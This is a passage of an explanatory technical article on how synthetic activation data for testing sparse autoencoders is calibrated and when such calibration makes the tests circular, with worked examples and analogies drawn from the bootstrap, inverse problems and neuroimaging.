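# Calibrating synthetic activation data from sparse autoencoders, and when the resulting tests are circular

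## Sparse autoencoders, synthetic activations and the missing ground truth

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal signals, or activations, of a larger one, usually a language model, to split them into parts that researchers can study separately. SAEs are a common tool in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. Nobody knows the correct parts for a real language model, so researchers can't check an SAE's answer against them. They therefore also test SAEs on synthetic data, which they build from parts they chose themselves. How far the results carry over to real models depends on how closely the synthetic data resembles real activations.

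### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked with Pythia-70M, a small open model whose activations have 512 numbers each. Activations in larger models have thousands.

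Each of those numbers usually responds to several unrelated things. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a model encodes a property of the text, such as being in French, by adding a multiple of one fixed vector, or direction, to the activation. A larger multiple means the property is more strongly present. Researchers call these directions features. An activation is then a weighted sum of feature directions in which nearly all the weights are zero, because most properties are absent from most tokens.

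There may be far more features than numbers in the vector. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, named this arrangement superposition and showed how it can arise. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Features stored in nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other, since one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours. Sparse features rarely fire at the same moment, so there is little interference. The researchers trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

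Neither linear representation nor superposition is settled for large models, although SAEs assume that an activation is a sparse sum of feature directions. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats linear representation as an approximation that holds in some settings, and lists counterexamples in which a concept occupies several interacting dimensions. It also calls superposition a hypothesis, partly because neurons that respond to several things can appear in networks that have room for every feature.

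### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE converts an activation $a$ into a longer list $f$, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$f = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The left-hand equation is the encoder and the right-hand one the decoder. Each entry of $f$ is a latent. The function $\sigma$ is ReLU in the simplest case, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Every latent has its own column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, and that column is the SAE's estimate of a feature direction. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

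$$\mathcal{L} = \|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{S}(f) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The squared term measures the reconstruction error, $\mathcal{S}$ penalises lists with too much activity, and the optional $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ revives latents that have stopped firing. The average number of active latents per token is called L0.

SAE versions differ mainly in how they keep L0 low. The original L1 version penalises the sum of the latents' absolute values, because a direct count of active latents provides no gradient for training. It also needs decoder columns of fixed length, since the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking $f$ and lengthening the columns to match. TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) studied in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, drops the penalty, keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to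 zero. One reason for dropping the L1 penalty was that it pulls every active latent towards zero, which makes their magnitudes too small.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) moved the limit on active latents from the single token to the whole batch, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and outputs zero below it. A penalty on the number of active latents controls how strict the thresholds become. A Matryoshka SAE usually uses the BatchTopK rule, but it must also rebuild the activation from its first few latents alone, and from progressively longer runs up to the full set, which pushes common, general features into the earliest latents. Matching Pursuit has no encoder weights. It picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats on the remainder until it has made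 k picks.

### Why a real model cannot settle the matter

Training a language model does not label any direction as a feature. The same activation can be written as many different sums of directions, and accurate reconstruction does not show which sum is right. Gao and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, an SAE with unlimited latents and only one active at a time could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for every possible direction, but it would reveal no structure.

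Some theorems show that the sparse sum is unique under certain conditions, and Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) adapt one in *Position*. It requires exactly k active latents, zero reconstruction error, and a set of directions for which no two k-sparse lists give the same activation. It also requires $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ suitable samples for n latents, which is already 940,800 for 16 latents with three active. Real activations are not guaranteed to meet any of these conditions. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights often share fewer than half their latents.

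So researchers rely on proxies, such as whether a person or another model can describe what a latent responds to, or whether a few latents are enough to classify text. These proxies have weaknesses too. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built SAEs with some components frozen at random values or kept close to them. On real activations, these SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.73, compared with 0.72, for causal editing, which tests whether changing latents changes the intended facts in the model's output. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that scores on two widely used proxies fell during training at some settings, so an untrained SAE would score better than a trained one.

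### Planting the features

The way out is to invent the features. A researcher writes a program, the generator, that produces artificial activations from directions it already holds. The standard form copies the hypothesis itself:

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\, d_i + b$$

Each $d_i$ is a unit vector giving the direction of one planted feature. The feature fires with probability $p_i$, its firing frequency. The coefficient $c_i$ is the feature's magnitude, which is positive when the feature fires and zero otherwise. The vector $b$ is a constant offset. For each sample, the generator chooses which features fire, draws their magnitudes, and adds up the scaled directions. The SAE under test receives only the sums, while the researcher keeps the directions and a record of which features fired in order to score the SAE.

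The experimenter must choose a value for every quantity in that equation. The number of features N and the number of dimensions determine how crowded the space is. The frequencies determine how often each feature appears in the SAE's training data, and if nothing else restricts firing, they add up to the average number of active features per sample, the true L0. The experimenter also sets the average and spread of the magnitudes. Directions are usually random, and are sometimes then adjusted to push them apart.

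Simulating correlated features requires a more complex generator. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a large synthetic benchmark, draws one number per feature from correlated bell curves and lets feature i fire when its number exceeds $\Phi^{-1}(1-p_i)$, the level that a standard bell curve exceeds with probability $p_i$. Each feature keeps its own frequency, but chosen features fire together more often than they would by chance. The generator can also arrange features in trees, so that "golden retriever" fires only when "dog" does. Simpler generators omit both correlations and trees. For example, the one in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) picks exactly five features at random for every sample.

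### Three features in two dimensions

A case small enough to do by hand shows what the SAE is up against. Put three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with no offset:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

If each of three features fires independently on 10% of samples, always with magnitude 2, about 73% of samples contain no active feature, 24% contain one, and just under 3% contain two or more.

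Suppose only feature 1 fires, so the activation is (2, 0), and the SAE uses the true directions as both encoder and decoder weights, with no biases. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and gets 2, −1 and −1. The two negative values are interference. ReLU removes them, and the decoder rebuilds (2, 0) exactly.

When features 1 and 2 fire together, the activation is (1, 1.73) and the encoder returns 1, 1 and −2. The right latents fire, but at half their true magnitude, so the reconstruction is half as long as it should be. Better encoder weights cannot fully fix this. To give the correct value for feature 1 when it fires alone, with feature 2, and with feature 3, a latent would have to output 2 for every input, even when feature 1 is off.

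A single latent pointing halfway between features 1 and 2, along (0.5, 0.87), can also rebuild the pair's activation perfectly. It does so with a coefficient of 2, which halves the L1 penalty from the 4 incurred by using a separate latent for each feature. If the features fire independently, the pair occurs on only 1% of samples, so this blended latent lowers the average penalty very little. If the researcher sets the correlation so that the pair occurs on 8% of samples, with each feature still firing on 10%, the blend lowers the average penalty much more, even though it matches none of the planted features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a weak sign of this at larger scale. As they strengthened the correlations in their benchmark, reconstruction mostly improved, but the latents became slightly worse at detecting the true features.

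### Scoring the answer

Explained variance measures reconstruction. It is one minus the average squared error, divided by the error that would result from always guessing the mean activation:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|a - \mathbb{E}[a]\|_2^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The formula never mentions the planted features, so researchers can compute it on real activations too.

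Measuring recovery, meaning how closely the latents match the planted features, requires knowing those features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) compares directions using absolute cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same or opposite directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. An algorithm pairs latents with features one to one to maximize the total similarity, and the score is the average over the pairs. If an SAE in the plane above has found features 1 and 3 but has the blend in place of feature 2, the similarities are 1, 1 and 0.5, and the MCC is 0.83. This score is misleadingly high because directions in two dimensions tend to be fairly similar, whereas unrelated directions in hundreds of dimensions have similarities near zero. Korznikov and colleagues use a looser variant that matches each feature to its nearest latent, so two features may be matched to the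 same one.

F1 measures how well each latent's firing matches the activity of the feature whose direction is closest to its own. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature was active, recall is the share of the feature's activations on which the latent fired, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). A latent that fires 100 times, 80 of them correctly, for a feature that was active 160 times has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.62.

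The scores can disagree badly. The results page of Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench* lists these averages for SAEs with about 25 active latents per sample:

| SAE version | Explained variance | MCC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Pursuit | 0.835 | 0.693 | 0.446 |
| JumpReLU | 0.795 | 0.753 | 0.732 |
| BatchTopK | 0.792 | 0.757 | 0.732 |
| Matryoshka | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.879 |
| L1 | 0.765 | 0.604 | 0.556 |

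The Matching Pursuit SAE reconstructs activations best but is the worst at detecting the planted features. The activations do contain the information needed to detect them, since simple classifiers that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on the true firing record reach an average F1 of 0.974. Without planted features, a researcher judging by reconstruction alone would have picked the SAE that is worst at detection.

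But the result can depend on the settings of the synthetic data. Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and ran the same four SAE versions on two variants of the data, both with 20 features active on average. When every feature fired equally often, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered only three. When the frequencies varied widely, with a few common features and many rare ones, TopK fell to 43% and the other three versions recovered 7–9%, almost all of it among the most frequent features. Someone who ran only the equal-frequency variant would have concluded that TopK solved the problem.

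The variant with unequal frequencies is surely closer to language, but it is unclear how unequal they should be, or how to set the magnitudes, the correlations and the crowding of the directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they do not know how to set the number of features, the correlation levels or the degree of superposition, because nobody knows the true features of a real model. Calibration means choosing these numbers so that the synthetic activations resemble real ones, and the most convenient way to measure them on a real model is with another sparse autoencoder.

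## Where the numbers in existing generators come from

Researchers assumed most of the numbers in published generators. They took a few from word counts or the lengths of real activations, and a few more from SAEs trained on real models. In at least one experiment, they copied the feature directions from a trained SAE. The source of each number matters because only those taken from SAEs can carry an SAE's mistakes into the data used to test later SAEs.

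### Early generators

In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. They justified sparsity by noting that most positions in an image do not contain a dog's head and most words do not refer to any particular person. These examples support a low firing frequency but do not specify one. Elhage and colleagues did not need a specific figure because their experiments covered the range from dense to sparse.

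In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) generated synthetic data to test SAEs. They made the firing frequencies fall exponentially from one feature to the next and made features fire in correlated groups. Hardly any SAEs for language models existed at the time, so they based both choices on expectations about real networks rather than measurements.

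Some recent generators also use numbers that don't come from measurements. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* uses 100 features in 50 dimensions, with magnitudes equal to the absolute value of a bell-curve draw plus 0.5. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which compares SAEs with another method for finding features, uses about 60 active features per sample and frequencies that follow a power law. It tests four exponents to see how much the imbalance in frequency matters, without settling on one.

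### A long tail from Gemma Scope

Korznikov and colleagues justify two of their settings by citing SAEs, starting with the number of features. They note that earlier synthetic tests had about two features per dimension, while SAEs for real models often have 32 to 256 latents per dimension. They chose 32, which gives 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. But researchers choose that ratio when they build an SAE, and nobody has counted the features in a real model.

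The second is the spread of firing frequencies. In their equal-frequency data, every feature fires with probability 0.00625, which is 20 divided by 3,200. In the unequal version, they draw each frequency log-uniformly between $10^{-5.5}$ and $10^{-1.2}$, so its logarithm is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The rarest possible feature fires on one sample in about 316,000 and the most common on about one in 16. The remaining settings have no stated source: directions are uniformly random, features fire independently, and magnitudes are log-normal with parameters 0 and 0.25. If 0.25 is the standard deviation of the logarithm, as in the otherwise identical distribution in *Beyond SAEs*, about two thirds of magnitudes lie between 0.78 and 1.28.

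For the unequal frequencies, they cite the long tail of firing frequencies in the SAEs that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released for Google's Gemma 2 language models in *Gemma Scope*. Lieberum and colleagues counted how often each latent fired over 20,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 20 million tokens, in a series of JumpReLU SAEs trained on one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model. These SAEs ranged in width from 16,384 to 524,288 latents, with about 50 latents active per token.

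Their histograms show many rare latents, but a log-uniform range matches them only loosely. A log-uniform distribution is flat on a logarithmic scale, whereas the histograms have a peak that moves towards lower frequencies as the SAE gets wider. Some of this shift is arithmetic, because fifty active latents give an average frequency of 0.31% in an SAE with 16,384 latents but 0.0095% in one with 524,288. The tail that a researcher copies therefore depends on the width of the SAE they look at. The histograms also have a separate cluster of latents that fire extremely often, which a maximum frequency of one sample in 16 probably excludes. Lieberum and colleagues mention that the same cluster appears in TopK SAEs but not in Gated SAEs, so the frequent end also depends on the type of SAE.

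Korznikov and colleagues do not explain how they chose their two endpoints, and the requirement of 20 active features does not determine them. A range from $10^{-4.5}$ to $10^{-1.34}$ would also give an average of 20, but only 16% of features would fire less than once in 10,000 samples, compared with 35% in the published range. Their SAEs recovered almost none of the rare features, so the choice of endpoints could easily change the headline recovery rate.

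Training can directly shape these frequencies, as a later set of SAEs shows. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Gemma 3 models with a penalty on latents that fire too often. With a strong version of the penalty, no latent fired on more than 10% of tokens. A generator calibrated on these SAEs would have no feature above 10% because of the penalty in the training objective.

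### SynthSAEBench-16k

SynthSAEBench-16k, the standard model in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, is much more complex. It plants 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The feature directions start out random, and 100 steps of optimisation push them apart. The constant offset points in a random direction and has length 0.5. The recommended test SAE has only 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect any SAE for a language model to be narrower than the unknown number of true features.

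They measure how crowded the directions are by averaging each feature's largest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature, which gives about 0.15. They calculate that a billion random directions in about 2,000 dimensions, roughly the width of Google's Gemma-2-2B model, would be similarly crowded. The billion is a guess, but an error in it would make fairly little difference, because this overlap grows very slowly with the number of features and depends much more on the number of dimensions. The assumption that real directions are spread out like random ones matters more. The same calculation gives roughly 0.36 for the generator of Korznikov and colleagues, which has 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, so two generators meant to be realistic differ in crowding by more than a factor of two.

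Firing frequencies in SynthSAEBench-16k follow a power law, $p_i \propto i^{-0.5}$, where $i$ is the feature's rank from most to least common. The generator rescales the curve to lie between 0.4 and 0.0005. Average magnitudes fall linearly from 5.0 for the most common feature to 4.0 for the least common. Each feature's magnitude has its own standard deviation, set to the absolute value of a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5.

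The generator arranges 10,880 of its features in 128 trees. Each tree has 85 features, with three levels below the root and four children per parent. Siblings never fire together, and a child's magnitude rises and falls with its parent's. Because a child fires only when its parent does, the generator raises the child's probability to keep its overall frequency on target. If a child should fire on 1% of samples and its parent fires on 10%, the child must fire on 10% of the samples where its parent is active. A further, approximate correction accounts for the exclusion between siblings. An average of 34 features are active per sample. This number follows from the frequencies, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not match it to a real model.

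In addition to the trees, the generator adds correlations of rank 25. All the features depend on the same 25 random factors, which the generator redraws for every sample, and each feature has its own random sensitivity to each factor. With the benchmark's scale of 0.1, the underlying scores of two features typically have a correlation of about 0.05, positive or negative. These correlations are random and unrelated to which concepts occur together in text.

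One comparison with a real model needs no SAE. The activations have an average length of 28, with a standard deviation of 5, which matches layer 10 of Pythia-160m, a small open language model. This is a useful check, but it settles less than it might seem to. When directions are nearly perpendicular, the squared length of an activation is close to the sum of the squared magnitudes of its active features:

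$$\|a\|^2 \approx L_0 \times \overline{c^2}, \qquad 28^2 = 784 \approx 34 \times 4.8^2$$

Here $\overline{c^2}$ is the average squared magnitude of an active feature. Twice as many active features, each with a magnitude of about 3.4, would produce the same average length, so the measurement constrains a combination of L0 and magnitude but doesn't determine either one separately. Researchers can also measure the offset from raw activations. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* puts a large constant in one dimension and varies it so that the length of the mean activation is between about 1 and 50 times the overall spread, a ratio that can be computed on a real model.

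Chanin and Garriga-Alonso admit that they "do not know how to set hyperparameters" of this kind, including those for the trees. They varied several of the settings instead, and the overall ordering of SAE versions stayed the same.

Other work already uses these defaults. Chanin trained SAEs on SynthSAEBench-16k to test whether three of the scores researchers use on real models rise when true recovery does. The conclusions about those scores therefore depend partly on default values that nobody knew how to set.

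### Three citations for a power law

For the power law in the firing frequencies, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite three works, and only one of them relies on SAEs.

The first is Steven Piantadosi's 2014 review of Zipf's law, the observation that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, which corresponds to an exponent near 1. The law describes words. It would apply directly to features if each feature stood for one word, but some features presumably respond to a topic, a grammatical role or a position in the sentence, and their frequencies need not follow the same curve.

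The second examines a model without using an SAE. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) sorted a language model's behaviour into separate skills using its gradients, which describe how each prediction would change the model's weights. They tentatively found that how often these skills are needed to predict text roughly follows a power law. This independently supports a long tail of some kind. But a skill is a unit of behaviour, and may use many feature directions or share them with other skills.

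SAEs enter with the third. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked the latents of the open SAEs from Gao and colleagues by how often they fired and fitted this curve:

$$p_i \propto \frac{1}{(i+\beta)^{\alpha}}$$

The fit was close, with an $R^2$ of 0.982 overall and 0.996 for ranks 100 to 20,000. For 768-dimensional activations, as in GPT-2, the exponent $\alpha$ was about 1.0 and the shift $\beta$ was about 6.8.

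The general shape of SynthSAEBench-16k's curve comes from this literature, but neither word counts nor SAE latents suggest its exponent of 0.5. With that exponent, the 100th feature fires 10 times as often as the 10,000th, compared with about 94 times as often on Ayonrinde's curve. The benchmark's limits of 0.4 and 0.0005 probably steepen its curve somewhat, since they differ by a factor of 800, while an exponent of 0.5 alone gives a ratio of only 128 across 16,384 features.

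The fit was poor for the rarest latents, which Ayonrinde took as a sign that training had neglected them. He labelled a latent "dying" if it was among the rarest quarter and fired less than 60% as often as the curve predicted, and he added a training term to revive such latents. His Feature Choice SAEs go further and allot each latent a number of tokens according to the curve. This may well be a good way to train an SAE, but it makes the SAE a poor source of frequencies, because measuring them would only recover the power law he had imposed.

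The other frequency curve with an SAE citation, the long tail used by Korznikov and colleagues, has a different shape. Its frequencies are log-uniform, so when they are sorted from highest to lowest, each is smaller than the one before by a roughly constant factor. This is exponential decay, the form that Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had assumed in 2022. Both curves can be described as long-tailed, as in real SAEs, but they produce very different test data, and they differ most for rare features. If 3,200 features followed Ayonrinde's fitted curve with 20 active on average, the rarest would fire on about one sample in 1,000, while the log-uniform range extends to one in 316,000. Real SAE latents may lie somewhere in between, since the fitted curve overstates how often the rarest ones fire.

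### Directions copied from a decoder

In one synthetic experiment in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) took the directions themselves from an SAE. They were testing whether SAEs treat a combination of features as the sum of its parts, so that two features together activate all the latents that either activates alone, and no others. In most of their synthetic experiments, they planted directions that they had optimised to be nearly perpendicular. To make the geometry more realistic in this one, they used decoder directions from a Gemma Scope 2 SAE with about 16,000 latents, trained on the 640-dimensional activations from layer 9 of Gemma 3 270M.

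They used a greedy search to keep only decoder directions whose cosine similarity with one another was below 0.2, a threshold they chose because it left enough directions to work with. They planted the first 500, 1,500 or 2,500 of these. The filter removes close neighbours, which are much of what a real decoder might have contributed. Among 2,500 random directions in 640 dimensions, on average only about one of the roughly three million pairs would have a similarity above 0.2 in absolute value. By this measure the planted set is hardly more crowded than a random one, though it may still differ in subtler ways, for instance by favouring some parts of the space.

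Every feature fires independently with probability 0.2 and magnitude 1, values that were not taken from the SAE. With 2,500 features, about 500 are active at once in a 640-dimensional space, which is hardly sparse. McDougall and colleagues report that no latent in Gemma Scope 2 fires on more than 10% of tokens, so each planted feature fires at least twice as often as any latent in the collection that supplied its direction. Bolik and colleagues report that other sparsity levels gave similar results in their small synthetic model, which had 50 dimensions and used no decoder directions.

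They trained L1 SAEs of various widths on 50 million of these activations and compared the expected and actual sets of latents for up to 5,000 pairs of features. Sufficiently wide SAEs mostly passed. The worst failures came at a width of about 200 latents and got worse as the number of planted features increased. Even narrower SAEs could score well, but probably only because many different inputs activated the same few latents. In the comparable experiment with optimised directions, the narrowest SAEs did badly and scores rose with width. The number of dimensions and the numbers of features also differed between the two experiments, so the decoder directions may not explain the difference in results.

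### The sources side by side

The table sorts the settings by source, starting with those not derived from SAEs. SynthSAEBench-16k appears several times because its settings come from different sources.

| Source | Generator | What comes from it |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption, or varied on purpose | Elhage and colleagues | Degree of sparsity |
| Assumption | Sharkey, Braun and Millidge | Exponential decay of frequencies; correlated groups |
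| Assumption, or varied on purpose | *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* | Number of features, frequencies and magnitudes; size of the offset |
| Assumption, or varied on purpose | *Beyond SAEs* | Log-normal magnitudes; 60 active features; four power-law exponents |
| Assumption | Korznikov and colleagues | Random directions; log-normal magnitudes; independent firing; endpoints of the frequency range |
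| Assumption | SynthSAEBench-16k | Number of features; exponent of 0.5; trees; correlations; spread of magnitudes |
| Assumption | Bolik and colleagues | Frequency of 0.2; magnitude of 1 |
| Language statistics | SynthSAEBench-16k | Power-law shape, from Piantadosi |
| Model gradients | SynthSAEBench-16k | Power-law shape, from Michaud and colleagues |
| Raw activations | SynthSAEBench-16k | Average length of 28 and its standard deviation of 5 |
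| Usual size of SAEs | Korznikov and colleagues | 32 features per dimension |
| SAE summary statistics | SynthSAEBench-16k | Power-law shape, from Ayonrinde |
| SAE summary statistics | Korznikov and colleagues | Long tail of frequencies, from Gemma Scope |
| SAE directions | Bolik and colleagues | Up to 2,500 decoder directions |

None of these generators uses measured correlations; they either leave correlations out or invent them. Korznikov and colleagues left them out, and describe how to add structured ones "without arbitrary assumptions" as an open question. One easy solution is to use an SAE's recorded codes, the lists of latent values for real tokens, which preserve which latents fired together. Feeding those codes back through the decoder gives correlations, frequencies, magnitudes and directions, all from the same SAE.

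## What makes a calibrated test circular

When researchers build test data from an SAE's recorded codes, that SAE's mistakes become part of the ground truth. This can be harmless or can determine the result in advance, depending on whether the SAE under test makes the same mistakes and whether the score is sensitive to them.

### From real activations to a score

Calibration with an SAE follows a chain of six stages:

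real activations → reference SAE → measured statistics → generator → test SAE → score

The researcher uses a reference SAE, already trained on a real model, to take measurements. The researcher then trains the test SAE, which is the one to be evaluated, on the generator's output.

The reference SAE introduces bias because it misses some firings, adds false ones, and may merge or split features, all at unknown rates. The researcher then reduces its codes to statistics such as firing frequencies. Measuring more tokens makes these statistics more precise but no less biased, since the SAE makes the same kinds of mistake on every batch. The generator then plants features with those statistics, which makes them true of the synthetic data by definition, even where they are wrong about the real model. Training or scoring the test SAE more carefully will not reveal these errors.

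The bias inflates the test SAE's score only if the test SAE shares the bias and the score depends on the statistic that carries it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the rank of the correlations in their benchmark from 1 to 100 and saw almost no effect on any score, so a badly measured rank would do little harm. The spread of magnitudes matters more. At the default settings the Matryoshka SAE has the best MCC, but when they gave every feature the same standard deviation and raised it from 0.5 towards 10, the L1 SAE overtook the Matryoshka SAE and the other versions. A researcher who took that spread from a biased SAE could therefore rank the wrong SAE first.

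### An SAE graded on its own codes

Suppose that the true magnitudes of a feature follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that weak firings are common and strong ones rare. The reference SAE outputs zero for any magnitude below 0.5. The share of real firings it catches is

$$P(c > 0.5) = e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$$

The other 39% do not appear in the SAE's codes. The researcher then builds a generator that draws magnitudes from those codes, and uses the generated data to test an SAE with the same threshold. Every planted magnitude is above 0.5, so the SAE detects 100% of the firings. It scores higher only because the data leave out the firings it would have missed.

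A cruder calibration would have biased the result less. The surviving magnitudes average 1.5. If the researcher keeps only that average and draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1.5, the SAE catches $e^{-0.5/1.5}$, or about 72%, of the synthetic firings. This is still too high, but the synthetic data now includes some weak firings, because the exponential shape was assumed and did not come from the SAE.

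The same bias can reverse a comparison. Suppose SAE A has the threshold of 0.5 and produces no false alarms. SAE B has a threshold of 0.2, so it catches 82% of real firings but produces 10 false alarms for every 100 real firings. The generator takes both magnitudes and firing frequency from A's codes, so a stretch of synthetic data that should contain 100 firings contains only 61, while B still produces 10 false alarms.

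| | F1 on the real feature | F1 on data built from A's codes |
|---|---|---|
| SAE A, threshold 0.5 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| SAE B, threshold 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

B is the better detector of the real feature, but A wins the test.

### What the result is supposed to show

Circular calibration does not undermine the claim that a method works on data like the synthetic data. For example, an SAE with a threshold of 0.5 does catch every firing in data that contain none below 0.5, and the researcher can verify this against the planted features. But it is possible that no real model produces such data.

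The claim that method A beats method B is also safe if it concerns only the synthetic data. Researchers usually want it to hold for real models too, and there is a reasonable argument that it often does. *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) compared training objectives for networks that restore damaged images, using the same artificial process to produce the training and test images. It conceded that this might count as cheating, but argued that a different process would lower the quality of the results without changing how the objectives compared. This held when the researchers varied the width of the blur. The argument works if the shared process helps every competitor about equally. In the table above, it helps A much more than B because A supplied the statistics. A reference SAE of a different type from both competitors reduces this risk, although it may still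 resemble one more than the other.

Circular calibration most weakens the claim that a method finds the true features of a real model. In the threshold example, the SAE would score 100% whether 39% of the real firings were weak or none were, so the score is no evidence about which is true.

### The bootstrap

Statisticians have long simulated data from fitted models. In *Bootstrap Methods*, Efron (1979) introduced a way to estimate how much a statistic would vary from one sample to another. The method estimates the distribution behind the data, draws new samples from that estimate, and recalculates the statistic on each. The answer is exactly right if the estimated distribution equals the true one. The parametric version draws the new samples from a fitted formula, so it is similar to a calibrated generator.

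Hjort (1991), in *On inference in parametric survival data models*, showed that the parametric bootstrap gives the right variability only when the formula is correct. One of his examples fits an exponential distribution to data that may not be exponential. Its equations apply to the surviving magnitudes in the threshold example, which have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1. A researcher who fitted an exponential distribution to these magnitudes and bootstrapped from it would overestimate the variance of the estimated rate by a factor of 2.25. The result would look less certain than it is, so a wrong generator does not always make results look stronger than they are.

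The standard remedy is to resample the observations themselves. Hjort showed that, in large samples, this reproduces the true variability to a first approximation even when the formula is wrong, although the estimate is noisier when the formula is right. SAE researchers can't fully adopt this remedy because resampled activations, though perfectly realistic, don't include a record of which features fired. Resampled codes include that record and need no formula, but codes are the SAE's output rather than observations, so resampling them can't restore the missing 39%.

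Simulating from a fitted model also removes the evidence that the model is wrong. In an example from *Assessing Estimation Uncertainty under Model Misspecification* (2023), the errors of a badly chosen model form clear patterns, which disappear from data simulated with that model. The paper's remedy is to resample the errors of neighbouring observations, which keeps the patterns. For an SAE, the corresponding error is the reconstruction error. A generator that feeds codes through the decoder drops this error, along with any structure the SAE could not represent.

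The closest match to the threshold example is in *GraphInfer* (2026), a software package for modelling which variables depend on one another. Its bootstrap test gives too many false positives when many estimates are at the edge of their allowed range, because the simulated data are then sparser than data from the true model. An optional second round estimates how far off the first was by refitting the model to each simulated data set and simulating again, which doubles the computation. This helps, but does not fix the problem in general.

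### The inverse crime

Solving an inverse problem means working out hidden causes from measurements, such as the inside of a body from voltages on the skin. Researchers test their solvers on simulated measurements, and both the simulation and the solver need a model of the physics. In a textbook on scattering, David Colton and Rainer Kress called using the same model for both an "inverse crime". They wanted the simulation to have "no connection" to the solver.

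Practice is usually less strict. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of methods for the voltage problem, accepts a same-model test as a natural first step because a program that fails it must have a fault. For the next step, it recommends an independent model, or at least a much finer grid that isn't just a subdivision of the solver's own, and blind trials so that nobody can adjust the solver while knowing the right answer. In a more recent example, *AdjointFlow* (2026) trained a solver for wave scattering on data from an eighth-order numerical scheme and tested it on data from fourth- and sixth-order schemes. This guards against a solver that has learned the quirks of one scheme, but all three schemes approximate the same equations, so the test would miss an error in the physics. Replacing one reference SAE with another of similar design has the same weakness.

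The connection may also be accidental. Shimron, Tamir and colleagues (2022) found in *Implicit data crimes* that solvers can look better than they are when researchers train them on public data released for a different task. Anyone who downloads a table of SAE statistics to set up a generator runs a similar risk, since the choices that went into the SAE may not be obvious from the table.

Wirgin's *The inverse crime* defends the practice. He considers the problem of locating a flat mirror from a single reflected wave, using identical models for the simulation and the solver. The correct position is a solution, but so is every position a whole number of half-wavelengths away. One measurement therefore cannot locate the mirror even with identical models, and the same analysis suggests measuring again at another frequency. He adds that a mismatch between the models also causes errors. A solver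 that assumes a straight-line relationship will get wrong answers from data with a curved one, however well it works otherwise.

His argument applies to SAEs too, but mostly when they fail. If an SAE cannot recover features from data built out of its own directions and codes, the failure cannot be blamed on unrealistic data, so the researcher has learned something definite about the training method. The researcher would learn much less from a success on the same data.

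### Double dipping

In brain imaging, the circularity usually comes from choosing what to analyse. A scan measures activity at many thousands of locations, and researchers pick out the interesting ones for closer study. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) call it "double dipping" when the same data are used to choose the locations and to measure the effect. They examined 134 brain-scan papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one such analysis in 57.

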